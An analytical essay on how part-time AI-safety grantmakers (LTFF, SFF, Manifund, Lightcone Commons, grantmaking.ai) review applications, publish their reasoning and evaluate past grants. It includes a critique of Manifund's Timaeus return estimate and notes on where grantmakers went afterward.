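Lightspeed Grants, a fast funding round that Oliver Habryka's team ran in 2023, received about 600 requests for a total of some $150 million. Habryka found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met his usual standard, but expected to have only $5 million to $10 million to give. He guessed that with more time he could have found another $5 million to $10 million of equal quality. By these rough estimates, money was the tighter limit, but he may have missed almost as many good projects for lack of time as he couldn't fund for lack of money.

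A July 2026 round on grantmaking.ai shows how quickly a few part-timers can work when the task is narrow. Anton Makiievskyi supplied $1 million, and Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, who all had other jobs, reviewed the applications. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, grants were to be between $5,000 and $50,000. Applications submitted by July 13 were guaranteed priority review, and the team aimed to decide by July 28.

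The round drew 581 applications and closed in July. The outcome was as follows:

| Stage | Applications |
|---|---|
| Received | 581 |
| Screened out | 143 |
| Left to consider | 438 |
| Endorsed by a reviewer | 91 |
| Funded | 33 |

If the three reviewers had divided the 438 applications equally and read them all between the two dates, each would have read about ten a day. Applications also came in before the deadline, so the real pace was probably slower, but the reviewers still had little time for interviews or references. Grants averaged about $30,000, which limited the cost of a mistake.

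Only 5.7% of applicants got money, compared with about 30% at the LTFF in the year to March 2023. Reviewers endorsed 58 projects that didn't get a grant. Funding them at the average grant size would have cost about $1.8 million, so this round seems to have run out of money before it could fund every project a reviewer liked, though an endorsement may be a lower standard than a decision to fund. During the application period, a member of the team told a reader that the field seemed to have plenty of funding and not enough great applicants.

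### Ways to save reviewers' time

To save evaluators time, Lightcone Commons staff read each application when it arrives, tag it by subject, give it several ratings from one to five stars, and add a score from the AI-text detector Pangram. Evaluators can then skip unpromising applications without opening them.

This gives the staff some of the power that evaluators are supposed to have. A reader of *Lightcone Commons* asked whether the staff would check only that applications were clear and complete, or would steer money according to their own criteria. Evaluators can ignore the stars, but someone with 30 hours for hundreds of applications probably won't. Lightcone could test the ratings' influence by hiding them for a random sample of applications and seeing whether evaluators chose differently.

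Letting evaluators skip subjects they don't know saves more time. An evaluator with 70 hours for 581 applications would have about 7 minutes for each, or 36 minutes if they considered only a fifth of them. Mowshowitz plans to leave out anything outside his main areas of interest by default.

The drawback is that an application might interest nobody. The SFF has required at least one recommender to investigate each application in the round, but Lightcone Commons has no such rule. If each of 15 evaluators independently considered a random fifth of the applications, nobody would consider about 3.5% of them. The evaluators' interests overlap, so the true share is probably higher, and the neglected projects would tend to be unusual. Assigning one person to each leftover application would fix this with little extra work.

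AI tools have become more useful. Mowshowitz found in 2024 that Anthropic's model Claude "only helps so much", but wrote two years later that better tools, including AI, had helped a lot. He still felt starved for time. The SFF used AI in perhaps five to ten ways in 2026, according to a reply to Habryka's announcement. In one, AI compared recommenders' notes with a checklist of seven features that had made past notes useful, and suggested improvements. Habryka wanted to give evaluators more freedom, so Lightcone Commons offers them a generous budget for AI models and lets them build their own methods.

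Funders in other fields have tried AI for the first stage of review. *The Future of Grant Making*, by Wagh and Hanna, describes a test at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social projects. Researchers built a screening system on GPT-4 and tried it with reviewers of varying experience. The system was most reliable on objective criteria, but GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the test is weak evidence of what current models can judge. Stanford Impact Labs describes a similar problem on a smaller scale in *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*. Its generalist reviewers, who are also short of time and often working outside their field, cut more than 70 proposals to about 15 before specialists see them.

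AI can summarize an application, find gaps in a budget or compare a plan with earlier research. It helps less with the signals Mowshowitz trusted most, such as private comments from someone who has worked with the applicant. Outsiders should benefit if recommenders use the time AI saves them on reading to call applicants they don't know. But if recommenders only use AI to get through more applications, outsiders will still depend on how well they write, and AI has made good writing a weaker signal.

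Sharing applications helps applicants more than reviewers. Lightcone Commons imported live applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so someone who had applied to one of them did not have to start again. But each import gives evaluators more to review. Reviewers save time only if they share their assessments as well, and Lightcone plans to let evaluators see colleagues' comments from earlier rounds.

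Shared assessments can spread mistakes. A commenter on the grantmaking.ai round worried that the first few comments or famous names would sway reviewers, and suggested collecting their opinions privately before the discussion. The team had considered hiding each reviewer's scores from the others but decided not to for that round. Collecting scores privately first would take almost no extra effort, and would show how often reviewers change their minds after reading someone else's opinion.

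Lightcone Commons now wants to hold rounds monthly instead of quarterly, mainly so that applicants wait less. If each round still took an evaluator 20 to 30 hours, they would work 240 to 360 hours a year, or about five to seven hours a week. LTFF managers worked similar hours in 2023, when they were falling behind. Smaller monthly batches should take less time, and Lightcone's evaluators are paid, have screening staff and are allowed to skip. But they also have other jobs, and the LTFF's part-timers found frequent deadlines the hardest to keep.

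## What do they publish about their reasons, and does it help?

Explaining a grant in public takes time that a part-timer could spend evaluating the next one. In 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) explained every grant they recommended, sometimes at great length, but by 2024 they were explaining only a handful.

### The write-ups of 2019

The April 2019 round made 23 grants, and the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the explanation for it. Helen Toner wrote one, Alex Zhu three and Matt Wage four, most of them short. Oliver Habryka wrote the other fifteen, and several of his were a thousand words or longer. He thought there were "more publicly defensible" arguments for some of his grants, but he tried to give the ones that had actually persuaded him.

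One of his longest cases was for giving Mikhail Yagudin $28,000 to hand out *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan-fiction novel about scientific reasoning, at two mathematics olympiads. Habryka split the question into three parts:

1. **Does the book change its readers?** He thought so, because many people working on long-term risks, including some of the fund's own managers, had come to the field partly through it.
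2. **Are olympiad contestants a good audience?** He expected them to be very able and still free to choose their careers.
3. **Could the team deliver?** He didn't know Yagudin and had heard no strong endorsement, and he called this the "weakest link in the argument". He went ahead because Yagudin was working with groups that had run similar projects, and because he thought little could go wrong.

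A reader named Morgan objected that Habryka had no evidence that giving the books as prizes was among the best uses of $28,000. The books cost $43 each, introductions to effective altruism were cheaper, and a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer was free. Yagudin answered that having read the book helped persuade the organizers to give it as a prize, and that they would not have accepted the alternatives. Habryka replied that grantmakers should fund what they expect to work best, even when they can't easily communicate their evidence to others.

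Morgan had a point, because Habryka could see the people the book had drawn into his field but not the many readers it hadn't influenced. Still, Morgan could challenge the reasoning only because Habryka had published it.

The fund probably never paid for the books. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) page lists $875,150 for 21 grantees, two fewer grants and $48,000 less than the managers had recommended. If the other amounts stayed the same, the missing grants must be the $28,000 for the books and one of two $20,000 grants.

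The online announcement drew 242 comments. One reader found it more informative than a typical report from GiveWell, the charity evaluator, but worried that Habryka now had to defend every write-up against uncharitable and sometimes rude critics. Another thought this treatment would make it harder to recruit fund managers. Habryka said he was "quite happy" with the reception.

The discussion also led Habryka to correct a mistake. With the applicant's permission, he had posted his feedback on the EA Hotel, which gave people working on altruistic projects a cheap place to live in Blackpool, England. He thought the people behind it had been too eager for press coverage. The applicant, Greg, replied that they had never sought any, and that *The Economist* had approached them and gone ahead when he asked for more time. Habryka then told readers that his criticism was mostly false.

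### From essays to a database

A year later, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report, Habryka warned that his explanations had become less detailed. He had not managed to publish the longer ones he had planned for the previous round, and he was cutting the time he spent on the fund.

EA Funds then made two changes, one of which was to let grantees opt out of public reports from November 2021. Asya Bergal explained in the discussion of *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (2021) that several people had not applied because they didn't want a public report. Someone who needs money for mental health support, for example, may not want future employers to know. This worry was reasonable, since a 2019 write-up had discussed a named grantee's burnout.

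Some donors disliked the change. Devon Fritz doubted that paying for individuals' mental health support was the best way to improve the long-term future, and wanted the fund to publish totals for such categories without naming anyone. Bergal liked the idea. Caleb Parikh, who took over EA Funds in 2022, wrote that it was mostly for donors who were happy to rely on its managers' judgement. Robert Jones replied that Giving What We Can was recommending funds, including those of EA Funds, to "most people", who could not assess the managers. This is a strong objection, because many people give to a fund to avoid doing this research themselves.

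The second change came in October 2022, when EA Funds replaced its payout reports with a public database. Parikh wrote in *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database* (2022) that the reports had been excellent but came out slowly and took time he would rather managers spent evaluating grants. Each entry gives the fund, the recipient, the amount and a short summary of the project. By 2025 EA Funds' *Grants Database* listed 1,591 grants. Anyone can download the list, but it doesn't include the managers' reasons for choosing them.

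Parikh had reason to worry about time. The LTFF made 263 grants in the year to March 2023. Explaining each one for an hour would have taken about as much time as one manager typically gave the fund in a year.

The LTFF still published occasional narrative reports, including one in April 2023 and another covering May 2023 to March 2024. Over those eleven months it paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants, but *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues) discusses only a few of them. These discussions are useful because they include disagreements and early results. For example, the lead investigator strongly supported a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which runs websites for people new to AI safety. Two other managers were not convinced it met the fund's standard, and some worried that the websites would give newcomers a poor impression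 of the field. The managers approved the grant by vote.

According to the report, 25 grantees, who together received $790,251, asked the fund not to name them, and another 13, who received $529,819, asked for no public report at all. The two sums equal about a quarter of what the fund paid out. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, described one of the unnamed grants, $17,000 for research on the security of new biotechnology. Zhang thought it might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year, but had become somewhat more doubtful about anonymity in general. Zhang suspected that some grantees asked for it only because having a public funder can be annoying. Another manager disagreed.

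### Invented grants near the threshold

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) also used invented grants to inform donors without identifying anyone. It based those in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* on Parikh's ranking of the previous six months of applications. Later in 2023, it published a second set to illustrate grants it had narrowly rejected for lack of money, basing each on one to three real applications. When donations let the fund lower its threshold, Zhang told donors to read the second set as grants it would now narrowly accept.

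For a donor, these descriptions can be more useful than a list of successes. A fund will usually pay for its best applications anyway, so an extra donation mostly funds grants close to the threshold. One reader had been sad to lose the full reports, but became much more likely to recommend the LTFF after reading the first set of descriptions.

The drawback of fictional grants is that nobody can check how they turned out, or whether the managers picked representative examples. Some readers also wanted to know more about the threshold for funding. One suggested including grants that had just passed, so that borderline applicants would be less discouraged, and was told that these looked much like the rejected ones. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* mixed grants at the threshold with grants just below it, and a reader complained that the two groups were not labelled.

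### What the other bodies show

The table compares what outsiders can learn about a grant.

| Body | Public record | Who can read the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF, 2019 | Recipient, amount and purpose | Everyone, for every grant |
| LTFF, from late 2022 | The same, unless the grantee opts out | Everyone, for selected grants |
| Manifund | Full proposal, amount, regrantor and recipient | Everyone |
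| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recipient, amount by track and purpose | Funders and other recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | No results published by November 1, 2026 | Funders and evaluators, if the author shares them |

The forecasting website Metaculus has received funding under two of these policies. In 2019 Habryka wrote several paragraphs about a $70,000 LTFF grant to it. He explained that he had not recommended the $150,000 it requested because nobody was working on the project full-time. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $750,000 for Metaculus. According to the public list, $665,000 came from the Main Track and $85,000 from the Freedom Track, and the purpose was "General support".

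The SFF's figures show some disagreements. For instance, speculators had awarded the Secure AI Project $520,000 before the 2025 round, but the recommenders supported only $383,000. An outsider can't tell whether the recommenders doubted the project or just thought it had enough money. The recommenders do write notes on the applications they evaluate, and the fund asks them to give applicants some feedback.

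Lightcone Commons encourages evaluators to explain their rankings but doesn't require it. Evaluators decide who can read each explanation, and *Lightcone Commons* says the widest setting shows it to everyone on the platform except applicants. Hiding explanations from applicants should make evaluators more candid about people who exaggerate or have behaved badly. Zhang has written about LTFF applications that looked good until managers learned something surprising in private, and a public write-up could rarely include such information.

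Keeping explanations from applicants also prevents them from correcting mistakes. If Habryka had shared his feedback on the EA Hotel only with a group of funders, they might have gone on believing that its founders had sought press coverage. Evaluators could avoid this by asking applicants to check the factual claims, without sharing their own opinions.

### Reasons that a reader can check

Manifund is the only one of the three bodies still running where the public can read why someone made a grant, but some regrantors' reasons are easier to check than others'. Joel Becker made a good case for funding Rob Long, because he specified what the money would buy and why Long might not get it elsewhere. A reader could later find out whether Long had done the five weeks of research. Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd said openly that they relied partly on Evan Hubinger's endorsement of Timaeus, but readers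 could already tell from Hubinger's own grant that he liked it.

The 2019 write-ups show the same contrast. Zhu justified three grants of $30,000 partly by saying, in almost the same words each time, that every conversation with the grantee had taught Zhu a lot about AI safety, which nobody else can check. Zhu did disclose co-founding a company with one of the three grantees, and said that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would judge their work.

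Habryka's case for Metaculus is easier to test because he predicted that it would struggle without someone working on it full-time. He said he could imagine supporting the full request if it found a competent leader. He also disclosed that he was technically an employee of the Center for Applied Rationality, which received $150,000, and that he shared a house with someone who received $20,000. Readers could take these ties into account when weighing his praise.

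A regrantor could explain in a few sentences what the project should achieve within a year, which other grant nearly got the money, why the amount is right, and whether they know the recipient.

### Is it worth the time?

The clearest benefit of detailed reasons is that outsiders can assess the evaluators' judgment. After the 2019 round, a reader, Evan Gaensbauer, went through the write-ups and judged that individual donors and large foundations would have missed 20 of the 23 grants, or 16 if you leave out those that had drawn serious doubts. This was only one person's opinion, and it doesn't show that the grants did any good, but Gaensbauer could not have formed it from the database.

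Published reasons also help newcomers. One reader of the 2019 report said they had learned from it what they might propose to the fund in future. But weak applicants can also use the reports to imitate the arguments that managers find convincing.

Publishing also makes people more polite. Habryka admitted to being "a tiny bit more hesitant" to speak harshly about individuals at the Center for Applied Rationality because he worked one floor away from its offices. If someone that outspoken felt this, more cautious grantmakers probably leave out a lot of criticism.

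A fund that can't explain every grant could explain its largest and most disputed ones, plus ten others chosen at random each year. The LTFF's last report covered grants its managers found interesting, so donors learn little from it about the typical grant. Explaining a random sample would take perhaps ten or twenty hours, and the selection would be much harder to skew.

Recommenders can also publish their own advice for donors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Big Nonprofits Posts* partly make up for the SFF's silence, because he has read many of the applications and explains which organizations he thinks deserve support. But he was one of twelve recommenders in 2025, and his opinions don't explain why the funder followed some of the other recommenders. The guides also depend on his free time, so donors deciding where to give in early December 2026 had no new edition.

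## How have their grants turned out?

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) explained their April 2019 grants at length, which makes that round a good one for checking whether their hopes came true. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) looked up what had become of those grants and the ones from November 2018. By then, the grantees had been given at least two years to produce something. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already looked into the results.

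### The 2021 review

Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and contacted hardly anyone, because he wanted most of the value of a full review for a fraction of the work. He checked whether each grantee had achieved the purpose the managers gave, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. He skipped five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest, and graded the other 23.

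| Result | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $30,000 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,000 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $27,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $37,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $35,000 |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30% to 40% and found it a little disappointing, but his table shows 11 successes out of 23 grants, or 48%. The rate would be 74% if all six grants with very little information had also succeeded. Those six were the largest on average, so more than a third of the money has no known result. Sempere at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

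He published his reasoning for only two grants. One was $39,000 for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated a cost of 7 cents per view, or perhaps 30 cents after giving Miles's other supporters part of the credit. He rated the grant "more successful than expected", but said its value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he couldn't measure.

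The other was $50,000 for Kocherga, a community center in Moscow. Sempere found the grant hard to judge from outside Russia and relied mostly on the organizer, who told him that it had kept the center open until 2020 and that the center then covered its own costs. Sempere graded the grant "as successful as expected".

Sempere showed the other grades to some of the fund's managers but did not publish them. He thought most grantees had taken reasonable risks, and that a bad public grade could hurt someone whose project had not worked out, especially if the grade was wrong. This was considerate, but nobody else can check 21 of the 23 grades.

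One reader thought the results looked so good that the fund must have been taking too little risk. Another noted that without the six unknowns, the grants split almost evenly between better than expected, as expected and worse, and took this as a sign that the managers' expectations had been about right. But the managers had not recorded forecasts that Sempere could use, so the even split mostly reflects his own expectations. The table also has no category for a spectacular success, as other readers pointed out, so one grant could have produced 99% of all the benefit without changing any of the numbers.

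Sempere noticed that people who had done similar work before applying did much better than those who hadn't. He also said that research with a clear plan usually went well, but admitted that he might be calling some plans vague because they had failed.

### Later reviews of the fund

In 2023 Giving What We Can evaluated the LTFF and recommended it to donors, mostly for its prospects rather than its results. It thought the fund had good applicants, a sound basic process for choosing among them, and plenty of uses for more money. It also knew of no clearly better option for reducing catastrophic risks. It criticized the fund's slow replies and the quality of its written reasoning. It found no good reason to prefer either the LTFF or a fund run by salaried staff at Longview Philanthropy, so it split its own money equally between them.

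That result is the closest thing to a comparison of part-time and full-time grantmakers in AI safety, but it is weak because Giving What We Can had helped set up the Longview fund and had limited access to information about both funds. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) listed both among its next priorities for re-evaluation. Both then closed in 2026.

A second outside review, Nicolae's *Review of past grants* (2024), began with a $100,000 grant from the LTFF to Lone Pine Games. The July 2022 grant was for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no sign of the game. Nicolae also reported finding many worse cases, mainly creators who had published little and researchers who had published no papers, but gave no list or count, so readers can't tell whether Lone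 Pine was typical.

The manager who had evaluated the grant agreed that it looked bad in retrospect, and probably would not have made it in 2024. Money had been unusually plentiful in mid-2022, and good projects were hard to find. The manager also thought that most early-stage ventures end this way, and that $100,000 would cover only two to five months of a competent software engineer's market salary.

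In the same discussion, an EA Funds manager agreed that the fund should publish more reviews of past grants. EA Funds had commissioned some, but was unhappy with the results and was looking for a better approach. The manager hoped to make this a priority in the second half of 2024. EA Funds does not appear to have published the commissioned reviews or a replacement.

The LTFF had much of the evidence it needed to evaluate its past grants, because grantees sent in progress reports every six months. One LTFF manager wrote in Zhang's 2023 question session that competent funders would have careful retrospective evaluations and detailed estimates of what their grants were worth, and that "we aren't very competent". The fund's managers sometimes named grants they were proud of. When Asya Bergal announced that she would step down as chair, she picked out seven, including those to Miles, Manifold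 Markets and the research training program MATS. Her list is useful for identifying candidates for the fund's best grants, but it leaves out hundreds of others.

There appears to be no systematic review of the LTFF's results from 2024 or later, and no published survey of its grantees. The only numbers therefore come from one person's quick search, which covered less than 3% of the fund's more than 820 grants.

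### Comparing one program with another

The evidence on other programs is mostly opinion. The LTFF manager who guessed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made more bad grants but no greater number of outstanding ones made the same criticism of the FTX Future Fund and its regrantors. The manager thought the LTFF had achieved more per dollar than the Future Fund, which was trying to move a lot of money quickly at a time when cost-effectiveness seemed less important. If so, haste may explain the difference better than regrantors deciding alone.

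As indirect evidence, the manager also pointed out that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the SFF had both given the LTFF money to grant onward, while the LTFF had never given money to either of them. This suggests that they respected its judgement, though the manager said it could also mean that the LTFF was less humble than they were.

The SFF's "impact futures" don't fill the gap, because they record recommenders' early opinions rather than results.

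### Manifund's best grants

Manifund has published more about its results than the other programs have. In 2026 it reviewed its early regrants and described those it considered its greatest successes. The table shows what each grant led to and one reason it is hard to say how much credit the regrantors deserve.

| Grant | What followed | Difficulty in assigning credit |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, $143,000 (2023) | Merged into Resolution, which received $160M from Coefficient | The SFF gave about three times as much a few months later |
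| Joseph Bloom, $25,000, and Neuronpedia, $2,500 (2023) | Widely used tools for studying the inside of AI models | Bloom had already worked independently for six months |
| Rob Long, $7,200 (2023) | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2M and assessed the welfare of Claude Opus 4 | The grant paid for five weeks of work, a year before Eleos began |
| WMDP benchmark, $190,000 (2024) | The standard test in research on making models forget dangerous knowledge | The regrantor was also an author |
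| ChinaTalk, $38,000 (2023–24) | Grew from a part-time project to five full-time staff | It already had 26,000 subscribers |
| Apollo Research, $335,000 (2023) | Grew from eight people to about 40 and tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic | It had already raised $2M |

Neuronpedia began as a proposal for a game but later became research infrastructure that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. The LTFF and the SFF both funded it afterwards. A reviewer who checked only whether the grantee had delivered the game might have counted the grant as a failure.

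These grants add up to about $741,000, or 15% of the $5.1 million that Manifund's regrantors had given by mid-2026. The retrospective doesn't cover how the other 85% turned out. Manifund asked Claude to rank its past grants in hindsight, then chose the top five and the eighth for the list.

An earlier review was more willing to criticize. Jesse Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, chose three favorites and three grants that had suited the program less well. Richardson had recently joined Manifund's staff and described the opinions as low-confidence. The three poor fits were:

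- $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, which might speed up AI development.
- $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks to a publication run by Hendrycks's own organization, the Center for AI Safety.
- $100,000 from Adam Gleave to SaferAI, a policy group that Richardson feared was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders.

Austin Chen added that each of the three was a large grant from a single, very busy regrantor to an established organization. He didn't think the grants were necessarily bad, only that other funders could have made them just as easily. Hendrycks disputed his grant's inclusion because the publication had been running for only two weeks. Gleave defended the SaferAI grant, partly because the group couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

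Success stories can also get simpler when they are retold. Richardson reported that Gavin Leech's 2024 survey of AI safety research received $9,000 from two regrantors, $5,000 from Open Philanthropy and $12,000 from other donors. The survey got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous year's edition, and Leech never made a planned version for policymakers. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less enthusiastic about the result than Richardson was. In 2026, Manifund wrote that Nanda had given $8,000 and Coefficient had funded "the rest".

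### How $143,000 became $7.6 million

Manifund's boldest claim is that the Timaeus grant alone justifies everything its regrantors have spent. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the grant as if it had been an investment in a startup:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including about $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors and $455,000 from the SFF.
2. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, which received $160 million. About half of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus, but Manifund credits Timaeus with only 20% of the money, or $32 million.
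3. $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
4. The regrantors' $143,000, multiplied by 53, is $7.6 million, compared with a total regranting budget of $5.2 million.

The calculation assumes that Timaeus "sold" the same share of itself every year. If a startup sells 20% of its shares for $600,000 and later sells another 20% for $32 million, its price has risen 53-fold. But Manifund leaves out that each sale of new shares leaves the earlier investors with a smaller part of the company. Timaeus raised money in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so if it had sold 20% each time, the regrantors would have kept only 51% of their original stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), worth $3.9 million. For the grant to cover the whole budget, Timaeus could have sold no more than about 12% of itself each year.

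The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of the regrants |
|---|---|
| Manifund's version | $7.6M |
| Timaeus gets credit for 50% of Resolution's grant | $19.1M |
| Timaeus gets credit for 10% | $3.8M |
| Later donors reduce the regrantors' stake by 20% a year | $3.9M |
| Donors share credit in proportion to what they gave before 2026 | At most $1.1M |
| Timaeus had a 50% chance of doing equally well without the regrants | $3.8M |

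The $1.1 million figure counts the $3.5 million that Coefficient gave Timaeus in 2025, and would be lower if it also counted the 2024 donations. It is probably too low, because it treats a dollar given to an unproven idea the same as a dollar given to an established group. Still, under four of the five alternatives, the grant is worth less than the $5.2 million budget, and more than one of them could apply. Applying both the yearly reduction and the 50% chance would make the regrants worth about $2 million.

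The method gives the SFF the same 53-fold return, which would make its $455,000 worth $24 million now, more than three times the regrantors' stake. Manifund counts all of a year's donations as one round, so its regrantors get no extra credit for giving first, even though being early is their main advantage. If the calculation is evidence for regranting, it is equally good evidence for the S-process.

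### What would have happened without the grant?

Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have received its later funding without the regrants, and that they mattered because they let the team start several months sooner and with more security. If Richardson is right, the chance that Timaeus depended on the regrants was less than half. Manifund's comparison with its whole budget holds only if that chance was at least 68%.

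An earlier start could still be valuable. If Resolution spends Timaeus's $32 million over four years, and the regrants brought all of this work forward by three months, that is $2 million of spending brought forward, a very good return on $143,000. But the benefit would be much smaller if the regrants only brought forward the first few months of a small project, and Resolution would have started on the same date anyway.

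The regrants may also have attracted other money. Jesse Hoogland, Timaeus's founder, was "pretty sure" that public support from Manifund's regrantors played a significant role in winning later grants. Manifund (2025) thinks their comments probably helped Timaeus get its SFF grant. This is further evidence that the regrants made a difference, but it also makes later fundraising a less reliable measure of their quality. If the SFF gave partly because Evan Hubinger had given, its grant was not independent evidence that he had chosen well.

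The money a group raises is a cost of its work, not a benefit. Coefficient's $160 million reflects what its staff expect Resolution to achieve, and Resolution has only just begun. Richardson's assessment is better evidence of what Timaeus has done so far. Timaeus has published many papers, and Richardson judged that the research had confirmed its central idea, that abrupt changes during training shape the structure of a neural network. Richardson, who claimed no expertise in the subject, could not say how much this would reduce the danger from AI.

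The same problem affects Manifund's estimate for Apollo. Manifund guesses that Apollo's company raised about $20 million in 2026 and calls this a roughly tenfold return, because Apollo had raised $2 million when the regrants began. If we add the regrants to that $2 million, the return is 8.6-fold, again before any reduction for later investors. Both numbers measure investors' confidence in Apollo rather than how much safer AI has become.

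### Why results are so hard to judge

Manifund's regrantors had backed 201 projects by mid-2026. If each project had a 1% chance of becoming a famous success, whoever chose it, there would be an 87% chance of at least one. A program that picked at random from plausible applications would probably have a success too. To show that regrantors have good judgement, Manifund would need to show that they find successes more often than other people with the same opportunities, rather than point to the winners afterwards.

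**Skewed returns.** Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $25,000. Ninety achieve nothing, nine each do $100,000 worth of good, and one does $10 million worth. The fund has spent $2.5 million and done $10.9 million worth of good, but without its best grant the total would be only $900,000. A reviewer who sampled 23 grants, as Sempere did, would have only about a one-in-five chance of including a success that occurs once in 100 grants.

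Manifund saw this kind of pattern in a small experiment with forecasting projects, in which investors backed projects first and judges later decided what the results were worth. In *Austin's Scores*, Austin Chen found that three projects accounted for almost all the value. He had liked only one of them beforehand. He had thought the second was too geeky for its creators to finish and that the third looked like a scam. He also felt that his scores depended too much on how much time and money had gone into each project, so even his judgement of the results was shaky.

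**Unknown harm.** Whether the Epoch grant succeeded depends on whether a better benchmark makes the world safer or mainly helps companies build more powerful AI. Richardson believed such benchmarks raise the chance of a global catastrophe, while Manifund has defended the grant. If 99 grants each do one unit of good and the hundredth does 150 units of harm, the program has done net harm. A reviewer who checks only whether grantees finished their work would miss this.

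Scott Alexander also runs his own grants program. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a grant for a campaign to change how Seattle votes. The campaign's proposal lost, but a rival proposal that its opponents had put forward to draw away support unexpectedly passed, giving Seattle a new voting method. Alexander didn't know whether to call this a success.

LTFF managers also disagreed about an existing game in which an AI system turns the world into paperclips. It attracted 450,000 players in 11 days. One manager knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it, and could trace almost no lasting effect. The manager who had backed Lone Pine's game knew several people who had discovered AI safety ideas through the paperclip game, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. Fund managers who can't agree on the value of a famous game after several years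 are unlikely to agree on the value of a little-read research paper.

A fund's effect is easier to judge by comparing its grantees with similar applicants it rejected. Suppose 40 of a fund's 100 grantees succeed. Its money and judgement made little difference if 35 of 100 similar rejected applicants also succeed, but a large difference if only 5 do. Danielle Li's study of medical research grants included rejected applicants, but there seems to be no similar study of the LTFF, Manifund or the SFF. There also seems to be no comparison of grants by solo grantmakers and committees that accounts for differences in the projects they considered.

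Later funding is also a poor measure of success. Zhang described projects that the LTFF rejected because of private information, and other funders or private donors later paid for many of them. Measuring success by money raised would make those rejections look like mistakes, even if the LTFF's worries were justified.

### Are a few large successes enough?

Manifund defends its way of judging the program by arguing that giving is "hits-based", so "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". *Hits-based giving* means accepting that most grants will achieve little, in the hope that a few will achieve enough to make up for the rest. The manager behind the Lone Pine grant made the same case from experience. Lightcone Infrastructure had spent years of engineering work on projects that came to nothing, but the manager thought its successes had more than made up for them.

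The argument is right that a high failure rate need not be a bad sign. Compare three invented funds that each make 100 grants of the same size:

| Fund | Successes | Value of each success | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Bold | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Careless | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The bold fund does the most good even though 95 of its grants fail. But the careless fund fails just as often, so a donor can't tell from the failure rate alone which of the two they are supporting. The donor has to know how valuable the successes were, which the Timaeus calculation doesn't establish. Sempere replied to readers who found failures reassuring that repeated failure should normally lower our opinion of a grantmaker, unless we have separate reasons to think that the projects with the most potential are also the most likely to fail.

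One critic of the Lone Pine grant worried that hits-based giving meant nothing could count as a mistake, because everyone expected most grants to fail, and asked how the fund could then learn. Another reader wanted funds to label their long shots in advance, so that they couldn't call a grant a long shot only after it had failed. The reader also suggested spending about 2% of the grant money on an outside evaluator, which would have come to about $700,000 over the LTFF's lifetime.

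Other critics accept that most projects will have little effect but still expect grantees to produce something. A funder should usually be able to predict whether a developer will produce a game, even though nobody can predict whether the game will persuade its players to care about AI safety. By this standard, an unpopular game would have been an acceptable loss, but the lack of any game suggests that the managers didn't check the developer carefully enough or follow up on the work. An EA Funds manager believed that Lone Pine had put in the hours it promised, and conceded that the fund might have done better to pay in stages. But agreeing on the stages could double the time needed to evaluate an application, and the LTFF's part-time managers were already behind.

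## Does the role lead to a full-time grantmaking job?

Few part-time grantmakers have gone on to make grants for a living, and some of those who do had that job before they took the part-time role. They seem like obvious recruits for funders that need full-time staff to give faster answers and better follow-up, because they know the field and have practice deciding where money should go. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) hoped in 2018 that its new committees would give more people grantmaking experience, and Manifund now cites developing regrantors as one reason to fund its program.

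### Where they went

The table sorts 17 managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the 16 regrantors at the top of Manifund's early directory by what they did next. It leaves out people who were only guest managers at the LTFF. Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger appear in both columns.

| What they did next | LTFF managers | Manifund's first regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| Took a full-time grantmaking job | Bergal, Zhang | None |
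| Already had one | Beckstead, Parikh | Chen |
| Kept the same employer or kind of work | Habryka | Gleave, Hendrycks, Hubinger, Hume, Kidd, Mowshowitz, Sempere |
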